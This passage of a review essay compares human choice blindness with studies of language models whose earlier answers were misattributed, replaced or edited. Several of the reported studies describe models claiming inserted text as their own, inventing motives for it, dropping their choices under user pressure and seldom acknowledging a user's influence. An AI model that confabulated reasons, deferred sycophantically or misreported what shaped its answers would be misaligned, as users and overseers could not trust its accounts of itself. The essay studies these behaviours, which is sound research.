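These are good reasons to be careful about what an experiment measures, but they don't separate people from models as sharply as the surface view requires. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants noticed the wrong photograph and went along with it anyway. People who catch a swap because they remember the original face are checking a record too, in memory rather than on a page. In Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", changing the model's activations affected whether it accepted a word as its own, which is hard to explain by text alone.

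### Partial access on both sides

The partial-access view draws on separate studies of people and models. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report what they paid attention to, and Morris and colleagues found that people described their own preferences better than observers did. In language models, Lindsey and Atkinson and colleagues found limited evidence that some models' reports depend on their internal states.

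On this view, the best-known human cases are a poor guide to everyday self-knowledge, and even people who miss a swap may remember something about their choice. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better response from each of several pairs written by AI. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the rejected response, labelled as their choice, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, but some of their reasons after undetected swaps fitted the response they had originally chosen. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory, like the remark about the smile in the face experiment.

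The storytelling view is consistent with this result if the memory counts as part of z. But that would mean the original choice sometimes shapes the story, which is close to the partial-access view.

The most relevant evidence for models would come from comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with an outside observer's. Šekrst cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than stronger models trained on the same behavioural data did. She considers such abilities too unreliable to solve the problem of trust, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no information about itself beyond what an outsider could infer.

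If a model has partial access to its own processing, the accuracy of its explanations should vary with the question. It might report how much weight it gives to a candidate's experience, but not the effect of résumé order or of a random draw. Barez and colleagues describe a similar position on chain of thought, in which researchers judge its faithfulness task by task.

This flexibility could make the partial-access view impossible to refute, because someone could count every correct report as access and every wrong one as a question about something the model can't access. Smith and Miller made much the same complaint about Nisbett and Wilson's theory. To make the view testable, researchers need to say beforehand which causes a model should be able to report, and then compare its answers with an outsider's.

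### What each view predicts

The storytelling and surface views both predict that a model will explain its choices no better than an outsider with the same transcript. Good evidence of privileged access would therefore count against both. The views differ more about people, because only the storytelling view implies that human explanations work the same way.

The views also differ on what happens after someone defends a choice. Leibo and colleagues point out that people hear themselves speak, so their own words become part of what they respond to next. They cite a 1983 study by Schwarz and Clore in which people rated their lives less satisfying after writing vivid descriptions of bad memories. Vezhnevets and colleagues add that people infer what they like from what they have done. By the same reasoning, someone who has just defended choosing Meera should be more likely to choose her again.

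On the surface view, a similar shift in a model could come just from having the defence in its transcript. It may still matter whether the model treats the defence as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer shown as its own, but not to one credited to another model. This resembles people's attachment to their own choices, but the label saying whose answer it was is also part of the text, so the surface view could explain the result too.

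Some of the predictions below are inferences from the three views, and not claims that their holders have made.

| Question | Storytelling view | Surface view | Partial-access view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model notice a swap? | Only if the swap clashes with other information it has | Yes if the transcript shows the original answer, though it may give way under pressure | Sometimes, even without evidence in the text, and more often when its original preference was strong |
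| Was it committed before it answered? | Possibly, but its explanation will follow the answer it sees | Often not, and a later report cannot show that it was | Sometimes, and its activations should then predict the answer |
| Does it report the true causes? | Mainly when they are also the most plausible ones | No better than an outsider with the same transcript | Better than an outsider for some causes, but not for others |
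| Does defending a choice change later choices? | Yes, because the defence becomes part of the story it continues | Yes while the defence is in the transcript, but not after someone removes it | Yes, but less when its original preference was strong |

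## Tests that credit a model with a choice or words that were not its own

If a language model picks Jonas and someone later credits it with picking Meera, the three views differ on whether it will notice. Researchers have tested this by telling a model it made a choice it didn't make, by writing a different answer into its earlier turn, and by changing its words while it is still writing. The methods leave the model with very different amounts of evidence about its original answer, which affects how closely each method resembles the face experiment.

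Wu tested people and models on the same pairs of AI-written replies, taken from a public dataset in which people had already marked the better reply in each pair. Companies use such judgements to train language models, and Wu wanted to know whether the people and models that supply them would notice if their choices were swapped.

### People who explained the reply they had rejected

Wu's 50 participants each judged 20 pairs of replies online. After half of the pairs, a new page showed one reply as the participant's choice and asked for a written reason. On four of these pages, the reply shown was the one the participant had rejected, without an A or B label or the other reply for comparison.

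Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. Language models then sorted the written reasons by which reply they matched, without information about which swaps participants had detected, and Wu had the results checked by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection, such as "This is not the answer I selected" | 18 | 9% |
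| A reason that fitted the reply they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the reply on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| A vague reason that fitted neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The clearest confabulations are the 42 reasons that fitted the reply on the screen. One participant compared two answers to why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" because of that claim.

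The 69 reasons that fitted the original reply are harder to interpret. Wu sees them as a sign of implicit memory, but some participants may not have read the second page. Someone who has just picked a reply can write down why they liked it without looking at the text below the heading. They would miss the swap, but their reason could still be genuine. In the face experiment, by contrast, participants held the wrong photograph while they talked about it. Although 91% of the swaps went undetected, only about a fifth of them led to a reason that clearly came from the wrong reply.

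Some participants also knew more than their objections suggest. In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had not objected to any swap described what had happened. Wu points out that silent detection makes no difference to a company collecting these judgements, since the wrong label enters the training data either way. But it matters a great deal when studying what people know about their own choices, as it did in Grassi and colleagues' experiments.

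Many of the preferences were probably weak, too. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels on 56.1% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The replies are hard to rank. Even the dataset's researchers and its annotators, who know the task well, agreed with each other only about 63% of the time.

### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Wu then gave 200 pairs to each of fifteen language models from eight companies, all released in 2024 or 2025. The model chose a reply and explained its choice. What the user wrote next depended on the condition:

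- **Misattribution:** if the model had chosen B, the user calmly wrote "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger.
- **Pressure:** the user did not misstate the choice, but called the other reply much better and told the model to reconsider.
- **Control:** the user wrote the same words as in the misattribution condition, with the correct letter.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the misattribution in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials.

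In a pilot with 100 pairs, the model DeepSeek-V3 corrected the user 99 times. In the remaining case, it had chosen B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user credited it with choosing A, it named A as its choice, saying that A "directly addresses the user's request" and that B contained "an unnecessary and confusing tangent". This one answer looks very much like that of the participant who praised the dark hair of a woman she had not picked.

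Unlike people in the face experiment, each model still had its real answer and reasons in the transcript. The nine models that almost always objected could have done so by rereading them, as the surface view predicts, so their success is weak evidence that they would recognise their choice without a record.

It is more surprising that six models sometimes accepted the claim, since their own text contradicted it. But they may not have lost track of their choice. The user asked what made A stronger, and a model can treat that as a request to argue for A, as the shopper Swati did with her stockings. DeepSeek-V3 went further and named A as its choice.

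Asking the model afterwards which reply it had first picked would help to separate these possibilities. Sagana and colleagues did something similar with people in 2014 and found that participants who had accepted a false rating could usually still give the real one.

Wu also reports that models accepted the misattribution more often when their initial preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as strong if the model had picked the reply that the human annotators preferred, and as weak if it had picked the other, which measures agreement with people rather than confidence. A model could be 99% certain to pick a reply that the annotators disliked, and its preference would still count as weak. The result is therefore different from the finding that people object more when they were confident in their choice. It may mean that models are easier to mislead when they have picked the worse reply,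 which would be reasonable behaviour.

In another condition, the model gave only the letter of its choice in the first turn, with no reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six corrected nearly every misattribution with or without the reasons. The abstract's claim that removing the reasons makes blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%" describes DeepSeek-R1 much better than the group as a whole.

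Wu concludes that some models catch a misattribution only by matching it against the text of their earlier reasons. That may well be right for the four models, but the letter was still in the transcript, and a model that reread it could have corrected the user. Without the reasons, less text contradicted the user's claim. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length before it answers, but Wu removed that reasoning from the transcript, so in this condition the only visible record of its decision was a single letter.

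### Misattribution and sycophancy

But most models that had correctly told the user which reply they chose dropped that choice as soon as the user disagreed with it. Under this pressure, the median model gave way in 91.4% of trials. The figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models, because a coding error mixed pressure with misattribution for the other two.

For those models, this supports Wu's argument that sycophancy is a matter of compliance. It also shows why researchers should not treat sycophancy as a form of choice blindness. A model that accepts a misattribution says something false about what it chose before, while a model that writes "you're right, A is better" only changes its verdict, perhaps for a bad reason.

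The separation is less clear in the other direction, because a model that accepts "Great, so you preferred Response A" may also be deferring to the user, only under gentler pressure. Wu did not put the 50 participants under pressure, so there is no human figure to compare with the 91.4%. People who barely prefer one reply might also give way to someone who firmly prefers the other.

Newer models still change their answers to suit the user and seldom acknowledge it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that nine of eleven leading models acknowledged the influence of a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had affected their answers.

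A model might resist pressure because it recognises an earlier answer as its own, or just because the transcript contains a good argument for that answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put a model's first reasoning and answer back into the transcript, either as the model's own earlier turn or as another participant's solution, and then gave the model bad advice. The model was about equally likely to keep a correct first answer in both cases, so it did not need to think of the answer as its own. Putting the text back also made the model less likely to correct a wrong first answer after good advice.

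This is another possible explanation for the rise in DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate. A model seems more likely to keep an answer that comes with written reasons, whoever is credited with them, and without them it has less to weigh against the user's claim. The result conflicts with the study of overconfidence in initial choices, in which a model stuck to an earlier answer only when the researchers labelled it as the model's own. The two studies used different tasks, but the new result at least shows that the label does not always determine whether a model keeps its answer.

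### Replacing the model's earlier answer

To get closer to the face experiment, researchers have to remove the original answer from the transcript. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions with a language model's help, asked the model under test each one in seven different wordings, and kept only those it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Its preferences were much better established than those of most people in choice-blindness experiments, who choose only once.

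In the version closest to the face experiment, the researchers asked one of these questions and then filled in the model's turn themselves, with a complete answer arguing for the option it normally rejects. The user then asked what the model would go with if it had to give one final answer. After the model replied, the researchers used a last message to warn it that someone might have tampered with its earlier text and to ask whether all of it was genuine. The model could only answer "me" or "not me", with no reasoning beforehand.

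Wang and colleagues scored two things separately. Detection means that the model answered "not me". Reversion, which they call resistance, means that its final answer moved away from the inserted one. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% of the inserted answers and went back to its usual preference in about a third of trials. The two rarely happened together:

| Final answer | Said "me" | Said "not me" |
|---|---|---|
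| Kept the inserted preference | About 63% | 4% |
| Moved back towards its usual preference | 28% | About 5% |

Wang and colleagues give the 4% and the 28%, and the other two figures follow from the 9% detection rate.

In well over half of the trials, the model adopted a preference it would not otherwise have stated and claimed the inserted text as its own. Of the results from model experiments, this is the closest to a participant accepting the wrong photograph. The follow-up question does not explain the result, because the model moved away from its first answer only about 1% of the time when that answer was really its own.

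The detection rate of 9% happens to match the rate among Wu's human participants, but the two figures mean different things. The participants had to raise the matter themselves. The model received a direct question that mentioned tampering, and people who hear about the swaps before they answer usually do much better than 9%. The model did have a point in its favour: it never wrongly disowned a genuine answer. Wang and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine text that the model correctly claims:

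(9% + 100%) / 2 = 54.5%

A model that guessed, or that always answered "me", would score 50%.

Claude Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on replaced answers was near chance when the researchers asked only whether it had written every word itself. It rose to between 69% and 72% when they let the model reason before answering, or explained in detail how someone can insert text and what signs to look for. A warning at the start of the conversation also improved accuracy and raised reversion, but the warned model dropped 12% of its genuine first answers, compared with 1% without the warning.

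Marchant and colleagues found the same pattern in people who expected the experimenter to make mistakes. A model that answers "me" may therefore still have had some information suggesting otherwise.

### What the model goes by

A model could detect an inserted answer because its activations still carry some trace of the answer it was about to give. It could also do so by reading the text and finding it out of character, as a friend might. Several further results in the same study favour reading. (They combine replaced answers with two other kinds of insertion, in which the researchers wrote only the opening of an answer or part of the model's reasoning.)

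When another model rewrote the inserted text in that other model's style but kept the preference and arguments, the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would say "not me" rose almost fivefold, and the odds for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rose more than twentyfold. The rewriting had almost no effect on whether Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference. When the researchers instead modelled the inserted text on real answers by Claude Opus 4.5, its detection of replaced answers fell from 9% to zero. If the model were comparing the text with a stored record of its intention, it should still have detected some of these answers, because they argued for the wrong option.

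The position that the inserted text argued for affected reversion much more than detection. The odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would depart from an inserted position were 32 times higher when that position went against its usual preference than when it matched that preference. The odds of detection were only 1.7 times higher.

The researchers also tried questions that the model had answered less consistently across the seven wordings. Consistency is a more convincing measure of preference strength than agreement with human labels. The more consistent the model had been, the more often it went back to its usual answer, but the rate at which it detected the swap barely changed, although the partial-access view predicts that a model with a stronger original preference is more likely to notice.

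Returning to its original choice is not alone evidence that the model remembers it, because the question about indie games is still in the transcript and the model can answer it again. Likewise, a person who sees both faces again and picks the one they liked before might be acting on the same taste, without remembering the first choice.

Five of the eight models in the study came from outside Anthropic, and four of those almost never denied writing a passage. The researchers wondered whether the inserted text was too similar to these models' own style, so they had it rewritten as pirate talk ("arrr", "matey"). Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 93% of these passages, while DeepSeek V3 claimed nearly all of them as its own.

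Something in DeepSeek V3's activations very likely distinguishes pirate talk from its usual prose. The model probably scored low because it answers "me" to this kind of question almost regardless of the text. If so, its score reflects the question rather than what information the model has. Wang and colleagues point out that the pirate talk may also have drawn some models into playing a role.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasoning of several models and asked them whether someone had changed it. The models had only slight success, and had trouble saying how the text had changed. They detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. A model with a private record of its reasoning should have done better with its own text, so this result too suggests that models mostly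 look for oddities in the text. It does not rule out that the models had a weak trace of their original reasoning and failed to use it.

### Explaining an answer someone else wrote

The most striking parallel with the human experiments came when Claude Opus 4.5 changed its answer. In one trial, the researchers inserted an answer favouring a manicured lawn, although the model usually prefers a wildflower garden. The model switched to the wildflowers and added, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." It had not given that first answer, but it supplied a motive for it and, when asked, said that the text was its own.

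Wang and colleagues found the same thing with moral questions. After they inserted an answer saying it was wrong to wake a niece for school, the model reversed the verdict and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". In 493 such reversals on moral questions and on statements about the model's own aims, the model almost never disowned the inserted text. When it objected openly, it treated the text as its own mistake or complained about the question.

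People have done much the same. In the survey of moral opinions by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, some participants objected to a reversed statement but said they must have misread it the first time. In everyday life this is usually the right conclusion, because people misread things far more often than someone secretly rewrites their answers. A model's earlier turns are also normally its own, so "I must have made a mistake" is a sensible inference from misleading evidence. "I leaned toward what's conventionally valued" fits Bortolotti's account of confabulation better, because it names a specific cause that the model had no evidence for.

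It is hard to say how common these invented motives are. In the replaced-answer trials on everyday preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 explicitly corrected the earlier turn in 22% of its reversals, but that category includes plain statements that it had changed its answer. In about half of the reversals, it only stated its usual preference without mentioning the inserted answer.

### Changing words as the model writes them

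Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, intervened earlier, while the model was still writing its answer. A language model answered a simple factual question, and whenever it produced the word "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe" or "rowboat". The model then continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 models that are free to download. The replacements were 100 everyday words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a popular name for false memories that many people share. Each model answered each of 100 questions once with each replacement, for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

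Nobody asked the models whether they had noticed anything. Three other language models read each reply and voted on four labels, any number of which could apply:

| Label | What the reply does | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Derailed | Becomes incoherent, repeats itself or dwells on the odd word | 62% to 97% |
| Corrected | Still gives the right answer | 12% to 48% |
| Flagged | Remarks that a word is strange or out of place | 1% to 46% |
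| Switch aware | States that one word has replaced another | 0% to 1.3% |

Fewer than 0.1% of all the judged replies stated that a word had been replaced, and some of those described the replacement incorrectly. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, wrote that "cello" had replaced "alphabet", when it had replaced "the", and wrongly placed the mix-up in the user's question.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is higher the less probable a token was according to the model:

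s = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token it then produced. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 25% has a surprisal of 1.39. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in an undisturbed answer to the same question. The increase ranged from 0.06 to 0.54, which means the typical probability of the model's next tokens fell by between 6% and 42%.

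Cetoli considers the gap between these two measurements the central finding, because every model registers the change internally and almost none can say what happened. The two measurements are indeed not closely linked. gpt-oss-20B had the largest increase in surprisal but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies, and Mistral-Small-24B, with the second largest increase, did so in 3%.

But a rise in surprisal is weak evidence that a model has registered interference. A misplaced "rowboat" makes the text after it harder to predict no matter who put it there, and another model reading the same text would probably show a similar rise. Similarly, the wider pupils in Grassi and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment showed that participants reacted to the swap, but not what they were aware of. Cetoli also compared the tokens after a replacement with the average for a whole undisturbed answer,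 not with what the model would have written at that point. Once a reply has derailed, it may be less predictable for reasons largely unrelated to any single replacement.

The 0.1% also reflects a much stricter standard than the human experiments used. Johansson and colleagues counted any sign of noticing as detection, so a participant could just say "that's odd" without working out that the experimenter had hidden a second card behind the first. The flagged replies, which made up 16% of the total for the everyday words, are the fairer comparison. That rate is still low for a change as obvious as "rowboat" in a sentence about the days of the week.

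The method also makes it harder for a model to explain the change correctly. If a model tried to say that a word had replaced "the", the software usually replaced that "the" too, unless it came directly after a quotation mark. One model replied "Lantern is replaced with lantern", which was probably as close as it could get to a correct explanation. The models were also fairly small, and many ran in compressed versions that may behave a little differently from the originals.

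Some models gave false accounts of the odd words. Qwen2.5-72B, whose answer ended with "Rowboat", wrote that it had meant to write "That's all!" and apologised for the mistake. Qwen2.5-14B, whose sentence about the alphabet mentioned a doormat, suggested that the user had made a typing error. Gemma 3 27B, whose sentences repeatedly mentioned scarves, wrote, "I was trying to be playful." Cetoli describes such false accounts as typical of replies that mention the odd word, but gives no count.

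A model that finds a stray word in its text can reasonably guess that it made a typing error. Playfulness is an invented intention, much like the split-brain patient's wish for a Coke. The models had no choice to defend, since nobody has a reason to prefer "the" to "scarf". The experiment therefore tests whether a model will take responsibility for words it did not produce, and is less informative about choice.

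Models invent similar explanations when researchers interfere with their reasoning or their idea of the task. In an example from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), a model normally included Einstein in about 99% of its answers to a question about the 20th century. When the researchers inserted a thought into its reasoning about how people misuse his name in pseudoscience, the model left him out. Asked why, it said that he had done most of his work before the 20th century. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) secretly changed what models believed the user had asked for. The models sometimes made up a story in which the user had changed their mind.

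### How far the tests can be compared

Detection rates in these experiments range from below 0.1% to nearly 100%, mostly because the designs differ. Models do best when their real answer is still in the transcript and someone makes a false claim about it. They do badly when the original answer is missing and the replacement is in their own style. People in the face experiment were in something like the second position, since they had only their memory to go by. So neither the high scores in the misattribution test nor the low scores on replaced words show whether models know their own choices better or worse than people do.

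| Test | What the researchers change | What remains of the original | What counts as noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues: faces | The photograph in the participant's hand | The participant's memory | Any sign of noticing during the trial, with later reports counted separately |
| Wu: people | The reply on the page that asks for a reason | The participant's memory | A written statement that this was not the chosen reply |
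| Wu: models, with reasons | What the user says the model chose | The model's answer and its reasons, in the transcript | A reply that corrects the user |
| Wu: models, choice only | What the user says the model chose | The letter of the chosen reply, in the transcript | A reply that corrects the user |
| Wang and colleagues: replaced answer | The whole of the model's earlier answer | No text, but the question and the activations from before the inserted answer | "Not me" in reply to a direct question, with a return to the usual preference scored separately |
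| Cetoli: replaced words | Every "the" as the model produces it | The rest of the sentence, and the activations from before each replacement | An unprompted statement that a word has been replaced, with remarks on odd words scored separately |

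## Whether the model had made a choice before it answered

Choice blindness can occur only after someone has made a choice. In the face experiment, participants had pointed to one photograph before the experimenter handed them the other. But Wang and colleagues inserted a whole answer into a model's turn before the model had written anything. If the model's activations had already determined which option it would name, the insertion replaced a choice, much as swapping the photographs did. Otherwise, the model had made no choice, and accepting the inserted answer was not choice blindness.

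### Asking a model to choose in secret

Researchers have used guessing games to look for hidden choices. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly pick one of ten numbers and then answer another model's yes/no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had picked. GPT-4o changed its number on about 43% of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed it on every turn. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden targets drift during the game.

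Shkolnikov replies that the model may never have had a target that could drift, since runs with identical transcripts cannot hold different secret choices. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, which removes the random draws, but the objection still applies. Each new question changes the transcript, so a model that works out its answer afresh each time can name a different number without having abandoned an earlier one.

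Shkolnikov tested this with two downloadable models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model a list of ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test software wrote the "DONE" itself, along with the answers to the five yes/no questions that followed. At several points it asked which option the model had chosen and recorded the probability of each answer. Other versions of the test put a choice into the transcript first.

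| What the transcript contained | What the model later reported |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly, and "DONE" | Answers spread across the ten options |
| A statement that its secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with about 99.9% of the probability |
| An option drawn earlier from the model's own probabilities | The drawn option, in about 99% of branches |

A branch here is a separate continuation from the same point in the conversation. When the transcript contained no choice, the model's answers varied when the question was repeated, much as Luo and colleagues had found. The answers almost never varied once the transcript included a choice.

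The spread of answers in the first version is also evidence against a secret choice shared by every run. If the runs had shared one, nearly all the probability should have gone to a single option.

Shkolnikov takes the second version to show that models can keep a secret choice when they have one. When the software asked for the number listed at option 8 instead of its position, both models gave the right number in all 160 cases. But these models hadn't chosen option 8 either. Someone told them they had, and they reported it as their choice, much as some of the models in Wu's experiment accepted a user's false claim. Accepting the claim was reasonable here because nothing in the transcript contradicted it. The result shows that models can read and repeat a statement about themselves, but not that they can remember a decision.

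The third version is closer to a real choice because, although a random draw picked the option, the draw used the model's own probabilities. When the software prompted the model to explain its choice, the explanation matched whichever option had been drawn. If the ten options were about equally likely, the true explanation for the choice was mostly luck.

### Telling a tendency from a choice

A model may strongly favour one option without having chosen it in any particular run. Repeated runs can reveal such a tendency. If the model gives the ten options probabilities p₁ to p₁₀, the chance that two independent runs name the same one is:

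p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀²

With ten equally likely options, the chance that two independent samples match is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. If one option has a probability of 90% and the other nine share the rest equally, the chance is 0.9² + 9 × (0.1/9)², or about 81%.

The prompt alone can lead a model to name the same option in most runs, so this consistency doesn't show that the model is remembering a choice. To find a choice particular to one run, researchers have to compare how often two branches of the same run agree with how often two branches of different runs agree. The table applies this comparison to the secret-choice game. Its last row assumes that each branch follows the drawn option 99% of the time, so two branches both follow it 0.99², or about 98%, of the time.

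| State before the question | Two branches of the same run agree | Two branches of different runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| "DONE", with ten equally likely options | 10% | 10% |
| "DONE", with one option at 90% | 81% | 81% |
| One of ten equally likely options drawn into the transcript | About 98% | 10% |

Knowing which run a branch came from helps only in the last row. In the second row, the model has a strong tendency, but the prompt produces it in every run.

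A strong tendency still matters for choice blindness. If the model would have named one option nine times in ten and an experimenter inserts another, the insertion contradicts the model's most likely answer. A tendency of about 99% also fits the definition of a commitment, since it makes the model's answer nearly certain. But before it answers, the model hasn't done anything it could remember, and it can arrive at the same preference again by rereading the prompt.

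Wang and colleagues used only consistent preferences, so their insertions went against the model's strong tendencies. This makes their experiment a better test of choice blindness than one in which the model would have picked almost at random.

### Secrets kept in private reasoning

A model can hold a real secret if it has somewhere private to write it down. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which a model thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the player has found an A and an E, and both "cake" and "gate" fit what the model has shown so far. If the player guesses T, the right reply is no for "cake" and yes for "gate". A model that can read only the public conversation would have the same reply probabilities in both cases, so it cannot be reliably right in both.

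Baldelli and colleagues present this as a proof that such a model can't keep a fixed secret. The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret. A model that would pick "gate" in every game with the same opening could stay consistent without remembering the word, by working it out again at each turn.

They then tested four models that reason before they answer, playing 50 games of Hangman with each. After four turns they copied the conversation, asked the model in one copy to reveal its word, and in the others asked about words that fitted the letters so far. A game counted as consistent if the model confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The models were consistent in 2% to 12% of games when they couldn't read their earlier reasoning, and in 82% to 98% when they could.

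The improvement was smaller in a second game, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The models were consistent in 2% to 26% of games without access to their reasoning and 16% to 82% with it, so a model with access to a written secret can still be inconsistent.

Hidden reasoning can therefore contain a choice that the user never sees. If the service deletes that reasoning before the next turn, the model may pick "cake", lose the record of that choice, and then tell the player that the word was "gate". This case is closer to the human experiments than the game that ends in "DONE", because the model made a choice and then claimed a different one.

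### Topics chosen before the first word

Models choose less evenly among topics than among a list of numbers. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a model eight open requests to think of something and explain why it finds it interesting. The requests were for a food, a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. The researchers drew 50 answers to each request at a temperature of 1. They compared a chat model with its base version, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

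In all eight domains, the chat model named fewer different topics than the base model and named its most common topic more often. G. and Lindsey conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before it produces the first token. By the test in the previous table, these results are evidence of a strong tendency, because the agreement is between separate runs. They don't show what the activations contain before the answer begins.

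To look for an effect of the planned topic, the researchers wrote the first few words of the answer themselves. They measured how uncertain the model then was about each following token, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token. In the hiring example, probabilities of 62% and 38% give an entropy of 0.66, while 99% and 1% give 0.06.

An answer might begin with "Haggis is" after a request to describe haggis or after the open request about a food. In all eight domains, the chat model was less certain about the rest of the answer when the opening words followed the open request. The base model was more certain after the open request, perhaps because it had not settled on a subject and the opening words narrowed the options.

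G. and Lindsey think the chat model was less certain because the inserted topic conflicted with the one it had planned. But "Haggis is" is also an odd way to begin a reply to someone who asked for any food, and the researchers found separately that unexpected words make the model less certain about what follows. The two explanations overlap because how unexpected a topic is depends partly on what the model was about to say.

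### Replacing the stored question

In a second experiment, G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, that there was a 50% chance someone had written the start of its answer. The model had to answer a question, look for signs of tampering and end with a verdict. The researchers replaced the activations stored for the user's request with those from a different request, but didn't change the words of the model's answer.

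In one version, the model chose a food in answer to an open request and correctly reported that nobody else had written the opening of its answer. The researchers then swapped in the stored numbers from a request to describe haggis, which was not the food the model had chosen. In the other version, the researchers began the answer with words about haggis, which the model normally flagged as inserted. The same swap made the stored request match those words.

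| Effect of the swap | Domains tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine answer no longer matches the stored request | 8 | A false verdict of tampering in all 8 for at least one timing of the swap, and in 5 when the swap began at the first token |
| An inserted opening now matches the stored request | 5 | The probability of a tampering verdict fell from between 56% and 99% to below 1% in four domains, and to 16% for chemical elements |

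The swap could change the verdict even when the researchers made it after the model had finished writing, just before it assessed the answer. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the stored request when asked for a verdict, and need not have noticed anything while writing.

In one ordinary trial, the model justified a tampering verdict by calling its first sentence "a bit more poetic" than usual. The instructions had told it to look at style, but the swap changed verdicts while the style stayed the same, so style cannot be the whole reason for them.

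G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic in the activations for the request and later checks its answer against that topic. The swap is better evidence for the checking than for the stored intention, because the activations from "Describe haggis" also carry the question itself. After the swap, the model may treat an answer about pizza as a reply to a question about haggis, and anyone who read that exchange would suspect that something was wrong. Asking the model to copy out the user's request after the swap would help show whether the swap had changed the plan or the question.

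The evidence is also narrow. The swap experiment used short, simple requests and a single model, which the researchers describe as well behind the most capable ones. The first version of the experiment counted a success at any timing, so the model had several chances in each domain. For the second version, the researchers chose the five domains in which the model already caught short insertions reliably.

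### Planting a word in advance

Lindsey's earlier experiment with the word "bread" avoids part of this problem because it adds to the activations without replacing the question. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned an inserted word unless Lindsey had added a matching pattern to its earlier activations.

He made the pattern for "bread" by recording the activations of a model about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He added this pattern to the model's activations while it read an unrelated sentence, just before the inserted word. He repeated the test with 50 sentence-word pairs and measured how often the model called the inserted word an accident, which he calls the apology rate.

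Planting the matching pattern significantly lowered the apology rate, but only in a certain range of the network's layers, with the strongest effect slightly past the middle. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one. Lindsey used three controls:

- He planted the pattern for a random other word, in case any interference made the model more accepting.
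- He planted the matching pattern after the inserted word, while the model read the question about whether it had meant it. This did not have a similar effect, so the pattern had to be there before the word.
- He asked the model to copy out the sentence, in case the pattern had overwritten what it had read.

The scoring was slightly generous, because Lindsey did not count it as an apology when the model claimed the word and then expressed doubt, as it did with "bread". When the model accepted a word, it made up a reason for having thought of it. It was confabulating about an intention that Lindsey had planted, much like the split-brain patient who explained why he was walking.

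The experiment shows that a model's judgement about its own words can depend on activations from before those words. It doesn't show that models normally form such intentions. The planted pattern may also have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so that "bread" looked like a sensible reply. Lindsey accepts that a model could look up a stored intention or recompute what it would have said, and that many cases may fall between the two.

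The main criticism is of a related experiment in which Lindsey asked models whether he had planted a thought in their activations. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials, and made no false claims in 100 trials without one. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a model could succeed just by noticing that something was unusual. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported planted thoughts in these trials too, even when the instructions told them to distinguish planted thoughts from the effects of the prompt.

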